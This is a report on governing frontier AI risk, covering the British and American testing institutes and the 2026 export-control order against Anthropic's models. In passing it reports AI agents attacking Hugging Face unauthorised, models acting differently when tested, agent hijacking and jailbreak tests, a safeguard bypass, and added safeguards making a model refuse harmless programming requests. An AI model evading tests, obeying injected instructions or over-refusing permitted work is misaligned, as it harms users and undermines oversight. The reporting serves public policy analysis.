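# Can existing institutions govern the risks of frontier AI, and what capacity would they need?

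## Frontier AI risk and the institutions that now deal with it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such models can write software and answer scientific questions. When run as agents, they can also use tools and carry out long tasks with little human supervision. Only a few companies, called frontier developers, train these models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

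There is no agreed threshold for what counts as frontier AI. Some laws use the amount of computing power that went into training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, says this measure may be becoming less reliable because developers now also improve models by letting them compute for longer while answering. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no numerical threshold. That definition is suitable for a survey, but a court would find it hard to apply.

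Three risks dominate the debate: cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose models. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, though it remains unclear how far the difficulty of getting materials would still stop an amateur. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. The report judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that current systems lacked the abilities for this.

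In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share and test AI models. *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026), in the conservative outlet Townhall, relayed a description of the break-in as the first major AI cyberattack that was fully autonomous and multi-step. Nobody had authorised the attack, though it was not a full loss of control, because the agents did not stay beyond their operators' reach. The reassuring judgement of February was made before the attack.

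### Why ordinary regulation struggles

Regulation usually arrives after the damage. *Of course the government should regulate AI*, a 2026 Los Angeles Times column, gives American examples: the Securities and Exchange Commission was created in 1934, five years after the stock market crash, and federal oversight of coal dust began in 1969, more than a century after black lung was discovered. A society can live with such delays if it can absorb the first accidents and correct course, but relying on that would be risky with frontier AI.

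Developers hold most of the evidence about frontier AI risk. They know what data went into a model, what went wrong during its development and how it scored on internal tests, and they run internal models more capable than any the public can use. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) found that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Outsiders cannot simply build their own copy to examine, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Even full disclosure would not reliably show how a model behaves in real use, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently then.

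Frontier AI also changes while regulators examine it. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow by a factor of 11 to 64 over two years of drafting and negotiation. Both groups of experts call the result an "evidence dilemma". Early rules may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for solid evidence may leave it too late to act.

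The risks also cross borders, because a company can train a model in one country and sell it in a second, and a user can do harm with it in a third. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13, so most governments face models whose developers are outside their jurisdiction. Most countries, including many advanced economies, also lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

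Finally, some mistakes are permanent. Once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall them. An engineered pathogen would be no easier to recall. Regulators usually learn from accidents, but they cannot rely on doing so when the harm is irreversible.

### Who governs now

No single body is responsible for governing these risks. Twelve AI companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These are written policies on which risks a developer tests for and what it will do at given levels of risk. Testing institutes, chiefly Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examine models but have no power over them. California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report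 critical safety incidents, and Illinois will require independent auditors as well (Ramzanali and Lenhart, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, 2026).

The US executive has no AI statute, so it has improvised. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and in August it agreed with companies on a voluntary review scheme. It did not plan to publish the scheme's text, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The European Union has binding rules in its AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and are enforced by the European Commission's AI Office. Courts hear claims under older law on defective products and negligence, and Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, writes in *Slippery slop* that several judges have let such suits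 against AI companies go forward. International bodies mostly study AI and host discussions. The UN panel's 40 experts, for instance, have a scientific role but no regulatory one, according to *AI explained* from UNRIC, the UN's information service.

### What capacity consists of

Institutional capacity is an institution's ability to do its task. For frontier AI, it depends on legal authority, access, expertise, money, independence and speed.

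Legal authority is the power to demand something and to act on a refusal. The US Department of Commerce could make Anthropic suspend its models because export-control law gave it that authority. CAISI, part of the same department, tests models under voluntary agreements, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, and developers can decline to sign them.

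Access means being able to examine the models and the information behind them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy observe in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that an outside tester today works at the company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. Under those terms, a tester may never see a model that a company uses only internally.

Banking is the clearest example of missing expertise. The Basel II rules required international banks to disclose their internal risk models to supervisors, but the supervisors could not tell whether the models worked. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that the consequences of this gap became visible only in the 2008 crisis.

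Money pays for salaries and computing power. A realistic environment for testing an agent, such as a mock company network, costs much more to build than a chemistry quiz, and the UN panel found that few organisations had invested enough to build one.

An institution needs independence from both AI companies and the government of the day. Before 2008, issuers paid the agencies that rated their securities, and Nguyen and colleagues see the same conflict of interest wherever AI companies would fund their own evaluators. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control.

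Two members of the US House of Representatives released a draft package of AI legislation on 4 June 2026, which they later split into separate bills. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of these bills had reached the House floor by 17 September, and that the one on frontier safety was still waiting for a hearing. The executive was much faster. The Commerce Department imposed its restriction on Anthropic and lifted it within weeks. However, Ramzanali and Lenhart note that legal scholars regard this kind of regulation by presidential action as less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

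A serious shortfall on one of these six measures can undo strength on the others. Basel II gave supervisors authority and access, but they lacked the expertise to make much use of either. An independent evaluator without guaranteed access can judge only what a company lets it see.

The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, has published a readiness framework that covers some of the same ground. Its writing group rated 24 countries on 22 indicators in six dimensions, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Set against the six measures, the nearest indicators and the number of countries with what the group called relatively stable arrangements look like this:

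| Measure | Nearest indicator | Countries with stable arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Access | Information disclosure and transparency reporting | 10 of 24 |
| Expertise | Adversarial testing and safety auditing | Fewer than 40% |
| Money | Resource investment and implementation capacity | 7 of 24 |
| Independence | None | – |
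| Speed | Incident response and emergency coordination | About 40% |

The match is loose because disclosure covers only what companies hand over, which is less than an inspector with a right of entry could find, and no indicator measures whether a regulator is independent of the industry or of its own government. Several large AI developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, also contributed to the work. Even so, the pattern shows that governments have found it easier to write rules than to build the means of checking them, and only about a quarter of the countries have stable arrangements for reporting incidents.

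A framework of this kind rates what exists on paper. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) say explicitly that their comparison of seven countries and the European Union scores what official documents provide and does not estimate whether enforcement succeeds. Concrete cases are needed to show whether it does.

### Five answers

Whether existing institutions can govern these risks is in dispute, and the positions fall roughly into five.

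Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, holds that existing law and company self-policing suffice. He argues that models are software, that safety is a job for engineers, and that companies have no reason to ship unsafe products because they would lose customers. The business site Under30CEO notes in *AI Regulation Fight Splits the Industry in Two Camps* that Nvidia sells the hardware behind the boom and that any friction costs it money. President Trump has also encouraged "self-policing", the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). More surprisingly, Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, told an interviewer two months after the attack on his company that the law on cyberattacks already works well and mainly needs enforcement and some adaptation. His argument is strongest for harms that a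 court can trace and a defendant can pay for. It is much weaker for a biological attack, where a penalty afterwards would repair very little.

Khan comes closest to the view that existing bodies would suffice if governments strengthened and used them. She argues that AI executives write as if no law applied to them, although product liability, negligence and consumer protection law already do, and that state and federal enforcers should act immediately on breaches such as the Hugging Face attack. She also wants Congress to consider mandatory testing, breaking up the largest companies and independent supervision, which brings her closer to supporting a new institution. In its March 2026 policy framework, the White House also prefers existing agencies to a new regulator, but the framework imposes no obligations.

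Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create that new regulator, an expert agency that would enforce safety testing and transparency and also oversee data protection and competition. They compare American technology policy to old software that programmers have patched for decades without rebuilding. They see export controls, state disclosure laws and the rest as further patches, because each depends on a public body with deep technical and legal capacity, and they say no such body exists. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also called for binding regulation, on the model of agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration.

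Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, prefers an industry-funded body under government supervision. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he bases it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American securities brokers pay for their own oversight. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them to enter the US market. Industry money would pay for the staff and computing power that governments struggle to afford. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces statutes and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and that frontier AI has no equivalent of either. Axios found in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that by July 2026 Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman broadly agreed that outsiders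 should test frontier models before release. The main open questions in choosing between a new agency and a FINRA for AI are who would pay the testers and who could overrule them.

Others think that no national institution can cope without a slowdown in AI development or an international agreement. Phil Aroneanu, whose advocacy group Irreplaceable campaigns for a halt to all frontier development, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress, which moves slowly, time to write good law. Senator Bernie Sanders goes further and has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence. Amodei has asked for an antitrust exemption so that companies can coordinate on slowing down, which Khan regards as self-policing. Such coordination would bind only the companies that joined, so Amodei also wants the US government to try to persuade China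 to slow down too.

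## The British and American institutes that test models without power over them

Britain and the United States each founded a public institute for testing AI models in November 2023, the month of the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Britain's AISI still does much the same work. The American institute began as the US AI Safety Institute, under an executive order by President Biden, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the following month, according to CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*.

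In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and turned its focus to American competitiveness and foreign threats. He also made it the AI industry's main contact in government. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro 2025) notes that its tasks now include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This mission creates a conflict of interest, because the institute defends companies' interests abroad while it tests their products at home. By November 2026 it had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it did nearly all its work under Trump as CAISI.

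### How a government evaluation works

A pre-deployment evaluation starts with a voluntary agreement between the institute and the developer. Under Kelly, the American institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directives. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes in unusual detail how access works. AISI has similar standing arrangements with the major developers.

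The developer then gives the testers access to the model, usually before release and sometimes again after. It often supplies a version with reduced safeguards or none, because developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal to write malware does not show whether the model could have written it. CAISI can also run tests in classified environments, where evaluators can use secret information that a company's staff may not have. Specialists from other parts of government take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

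CAISI's 2025 study of the Chinese developer DeepSeek is a clear example of what testers do with a model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and others were private tests that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. Private tests are useful because a model may have seen the public questions during training.

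CAISI also tested security by trying to hijack AI agents in a simulated environment, using malicious instructions meant to draw them away from the user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading American models, and hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. In another test, evaluators combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

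Agents that carry out long tasks are harder to assess. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for it. He gave the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the final booking will miss a serious mistake the agent made on the way, so someone has to examine every step, which takes more staff time than marking answers.

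Finally, the testers give their findings to the developer, which decides what to do with them. NIST's announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements". A developer may fix a weakness before release, and may describe the finding in its system card, the document where it reports a model's tests and limits. It may also release the model unchanged, since neither institute can stop it. Other parts of government also use the results, and some of them have legal powers. An institute can publish an assessment if its government allows it to.

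### Money, staff and influence

Reports disagree about the two institutes' budgets, mainly because some count a loan and others do not. In September 2026, a Bloomberg column in Mint put AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and said the government had given it £240 million in 2025. The larger figure probably covers several years, since £240 million would last about three and a half years at £66 million a year.

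Congress appropriated $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The institute also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for computer systems. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) adds half of this loan to the appropriation to get about $15 million for the year.

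The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, spends far less than Britain on testing their models. AISI's £66 million is worth roughly $86 million at about $1.30 to the pound. Transformer's comparison, which includes the loan in CAISI's budget, makes AISI's budget almost six times as large. AISI's budget is more than eight times CAISI's appropriation alone, which the Associated Press used in November when it put CAISI's funding at about one-eighth of AISI's.

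| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About £66 million (September 2026) | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan (fiscal 2026) |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff (September 2026) | Less than a third of AISI's total staff (July 2026) |
| Legal basis | No power to compel access | Voluntary agreements, and no statute that defines its tasks |
| Findings | Dozens of vulnerabilities found before release | More than 40 evaluations completed by May 2026 |
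| Ties to government | Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI | Staff informally report to a White House office (November 2026) |

AISI's results are also more visible than CAISI's. Transformer found that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models all list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found similar flaws without the public knowing, because developers choose what goes into a system card and some of CAISI's work is classified.

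Inside government, AISI uses its results to inform regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency. Other countries' institutes, including the American one, use AISI's free testing software, Inspect.

CAISI's published assessments include several of Chinese models, and NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that CAISI has revealed little about how it tests. Assessing Chinese models suits the administration. When CAISI released its DeepSeek study, Lutnick used the announcement to declare that "American AI dominates". The measurements may be sound, but readers have more reason to trust a tester that also publishes unwelcome results about its own country's companies.

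### What happened to CAISI in 2026

In April the government removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commerce Department told Mitchell (2026), for *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that it had decided on someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns was removed because the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic. The administration was in a dispute with the company at the time. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over.

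In May CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, then removed the announcement from its website. The Commerce Department gave no public explanation. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, traced the removal to White House officials, who wanted the announcement taken down while they completed an executive order on AI. Nothing in the report suggests that the agreements lapsed.

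Trump then signed the order, and in June officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more in model evaluations. Some secrecy may be justified, since a report on which systems a model can break into would also help attackers. But some officials told the Journal they suspected that Cairncross and his allies simply wanted more say over evaluations. They also said the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that the many agencies contributing to the president's AI agenda were working closely together.

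The halt lasted beyond the first weeks of the order. In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) asked Lutnick why CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, a subject the DeepSeek study had covered. He asked only about those findings, which suggests that CAISI may still have been publishing other material. But in November the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research.

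CAISI also had little influence on the year's largest decisions about specific models. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable offline. CAISI appears to have tested the technology only days earlier. According to Transformer, the test results counted for little and the outcome depended on a contest between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI had equally little influence when the government delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

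Fall later held technical meetings with Anthropic and, according to a Politico report cited in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*, was involved in the talks on restoring access to the models. The administration therefore used CAISI's expertise to help settle the dispute, but apparently not to decide whether the restriction was justified. In July it also left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, a new programme in which federal agencies coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities.

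Fall resigned later that month, after about three months in the post. An official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head and still held both jobs in November. That month, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others argue that being close to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI could gain influence and lose independence at the same time.

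### Who does the testing

AISI has recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from universities and AI safety organisations. It pays less than the private sector, and many of its technical staff took a pay cut to join. Even so, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts bringing technical talent into government among AISI's main achievements. Concern about the technology seems to be part of what draws people there. The Bloomberg columnist reports that staff privately voice worries about new systems, and that many want more government intervention. Strict non-disclosure agreements prevent them from speaking publicly, so the people outside the companies who know most about the risks are largely absent from the debate.

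CAISI has fewer people, but they are well regarded. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser, told a House committee in July that government struggles to hire people who could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants CAISI to attract them for "tours of duty", or limited periods of public service.

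That plan depends on people moving between companies and government, as Burns did. Few people who have never worked for a developer know how to test a frontier model. If the White House disqualifies people for having worked at the wrong company, the pool shrinks further, and candidates have to consider whether their former employer might fall out of favour. It is legitimate to worry about testers judging their old colleagues' work, but a government can handle that with conflict-of-interest rules that apply to every company.

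### Access that depends on goodwill

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting Britain's AISI test it first, which showed how fragile voluntary access can be. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of a model's pre-release evaluations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

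Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners, and added that "they're American companies", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The timing was awkward for the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who was at the United Nations that week proposing a leading role for AISI in AI safety and regulation.

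The administration reversed the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days, but that is the time between the first press report of the request and the report of its reversal. AISI had already been without Mythos 5.1 for more than three weeks when that period began. Even 17 days is long at the current pace of releases. Anthropic launched its next model, Claude Opus 5.5, three weeks after Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI released two models on the same day.

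AISI could not have insisted on access, because only an act of Parliament could give it that right. Such an act would help against a reluctant company but much less against a foreign government. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers, but it could not protect an American developer that defied the White House. A developer that had to choose between the two governments might well leave the British market for a while.

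### What voluntary status gains and costs

Defenders of the voluntary approach can point out that companies have already let government testers examine unreleased models and versions without safeguards, which are among the most sensitive things a developer owns. De Zoete credits "trusted relationships" for AISI's access. A company that expected every finding to lead to a penalty would have reason to supply no more than the law required and to bring lawyers to every meeting. The voluntary approach also has supporters in the industry. OpenAI lobbied officials to preserve CAISI's role and publicly called for it to have more resources and responsibilities, while Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described AISI as a good candidate for evaluating frontier models.

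But developers cooperate most readily when the findings are convenient. A developer that learns of a vulnerability before release can fix it and sell a better product. Most of the institutes' findings in system cards are of this kind. A developer told that its model is too dangerous to release would lose revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors if it complied, and it could simply disregard the finding. The Bloomberg columnist therefore wants AISI to have real authority, and questions the point of monitoring a dangerous technology without the power to stop it.

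David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March, has warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the deployment of models and hinder innovation. This is a serious objection to requiring approval for every model, but a much weaker one to the present institutes, which cannot delay a release.

Politicians can ignore voluntary testers as easily as companies can. CAISI had good relations with developers throughout 2026, but the White House still removed its director and halted its publications. Legal powers over companies would not have prevented this. CAISI would have needed protection from its own government, such as a statute that defined its tasks and required it to publish.

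### Proposals to fund, protect or move the institutes

Members of both parties support more money for CAISI. In June, the House science committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI into law and provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the institute will eventually need closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that sum but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right figure. According to Transformer's sources, a House rule also currently prevents the bill from authorising more than $20 million. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the larger amount. Kratsios agrees that CAISI needs more resources, and so does the free-market City Journal, in *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026).

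At $20 million, CAISI would still have less than a quarter of AISI's budget. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that it could do what it does now "a little bit better". The legal status the bill would give CAISI may matter more than the money. A hostile administration can reorganise CAISI now because it exists only by executive decision, but once it is established in statute, abolishing it would take an act of Congress. That security would also help it recruit. But the bill would give CAISI no power over developers, unlike a broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, which would have it license private auditors of AI models.

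The two proposals also differ on where CAISI should be housed. The broader draft would move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. H.R. 9363 only orders a study of such a move. Some lawmakers have discussed transferring CAISI to another department, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth and may not welcome a finding that hurts a leading American company. The Energy Department has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The State and War Departments, also under discussion, know more about diplomacy and military uses. A security department might protect CAISI from commercial pressure, but it would probably publish even less. The Journal reports that CAISI could share findings with the public and other researchers because it was a civilian agency.

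Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that if early access becomes less reliable, Britain's AISI should help build a domestic industry of AI testing firms. AISI would supply the shared software and help set requirements for testing AI used in critical infrastructure, and Britain's national accreditation body would certify the firms that met them. They also want AISI to do more research on neglected problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. AISI could do much of this work without seeing American models before their release, but ministers would have to widen its remit, and the same technical staff would have to do the work alongside their evaluations.

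## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave it only to organisations that would use it for cyber defence, in a programme called Project Glasswing. On 2 June the company announced that the programme would grow from roughly 50 organisations to 200.

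Mythos also divided the Trump administration. Some officials worried about cyberattacks, while others did not want safety reviews to slow the industry down. An early draft of an executive order would reportedly have made government review compulsory, and under a later one the government would have asked for 90 days of access. Trump was expected to sign the order in late May but abruptly postponed the signing, as Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). On 2 June he signed a version that reduced the request to 30 days.

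Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. They may also work with the government to choose those partners, though the order gives no criteria for the choice. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence. But another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

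### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, as Reddie recounts in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

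Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June. It required a government licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could access either model. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, in The Straits Times, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, gave no reason for the restrictions and said they would last "until further notice". Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night.

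### Why a rule about foreigners affected everyone

An export control normally stops a company from sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad without a licence. The Commerce Department keeps a list of more than 3,000 controlled items. It can also notify a single company, through an "is-informed letter", that the company needs a licence for a particular product. Lutnick used such a letter, so he did not have to publish a rule for the whole industry.

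The law defines exporting broadly enough that showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California can count as a "deemed export", even though nothing leaves the country. Lutnick's letter applied the same logic to AI models. Anthropic could not comply just by blocking users abroad, because the letter also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it had to shut out Americans as well.

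The department's authority to do this is doubtful. Lutnick cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule against exports that could help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, calls the use of these powers novel. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. Finally, the letter applied worldwide, although the military intelligence rule covers only particular countries.

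The firm accepts that the public record gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But export controls are a poor fit for the wider problem because they generally do not apply to software that anyone can download, such as models with public weights. They work best on models that the developer can still withdraw.

### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic had strong reasons to settle quickly. It had filed confidentially to go public only weeks before, at a valuation of more than $900 billion. Its technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June.

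The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but researchers with the Amazon report could check it. The administration did not comment on its reasons at the time, so outsiders had no government assessment to compare with Anthropic's.

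On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The list covered more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. Fable 5 remained subject to the requirement. The more dangerous model came back first because the government could approve its users one by one. But organisations that used Mythos 5 to defend critical systems had lost access to it for two weeks because of a weakness found in Fable 5.

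Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to his letter, quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report any malicious activity.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious bypasses, computing power for tests and research, and help with a voluntary industry standard. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. However, Fable 5 now refused harmless programming requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's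 account, found both extraordinarily strong.

Trump's order had described early access as voluntary. Anthropic promised that access after the government had taken its two best models off the market, and the department could presumably send another letter if the company broke that promise.

### GPT-5.6 and the power of a request

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when it released the model on 26 June. It had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer and limit the first group to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). This time the government made a request instead of imposing an export control.

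OpenAI complied but objected publicly. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), it said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including those who defend computer systems. Sam Altman, its chief executive, objected to the government "picking the customers", but not to extensive safety testing.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after more tests and meetings. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive". He had reason to be polite, but his remark is some evidence that officials did more than delay the release.

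The administration denied that it had approved anything. A White House official told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. A week earlier, Lutnick had said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as Gold reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. The official was correct about the executive order, but the statement was less convincing as an account of OpenAI's choices, since the company had just seen what happened to its main competitor. In a June briefing on Mondaq, a law firm had predicted that the voluntary scheme might become nearly compulsory in practice.

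### Other federal powers

The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, is the main alternative to export controls. LawAI (the Institute for Law and AI) explains how President Biden used the Act in an older memo, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. His 2023 executive order used the Act's power to collect information to require developers to report on the training of their most capable models, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. Critics argued that the Act is about producing things, not restricting them. LawAI finds that argument weak, but notes that governments had mostly used this power for one-off industry surveys, while Biden's order created a permanent duty to report. The duty had no firm basis beyond the order, which Trump later revoked.

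The Act also lets the president direct how companies allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. In theory, a president could use this power to reserve scarce AI chips for developers that met safety conditions. No government has used it since the Cold War, and LawAI thinks such an aggressive use is unlikely. Another part of the Act protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. That protection could cover the coordinated slowdown that Amodei wants exempted from antitrust law.

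The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict transactions with foreigners during a declared emergency. It requires a threat that comes largely from abroad, so it is hard to apply to an American company selling a model to American customers. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a developer that deceives consumers about its safeguards, but it would have a harder case against one that describes a dangerous model honestly. The government can also attach safety conditions to federal funding, but these bind only companies that accept the money.

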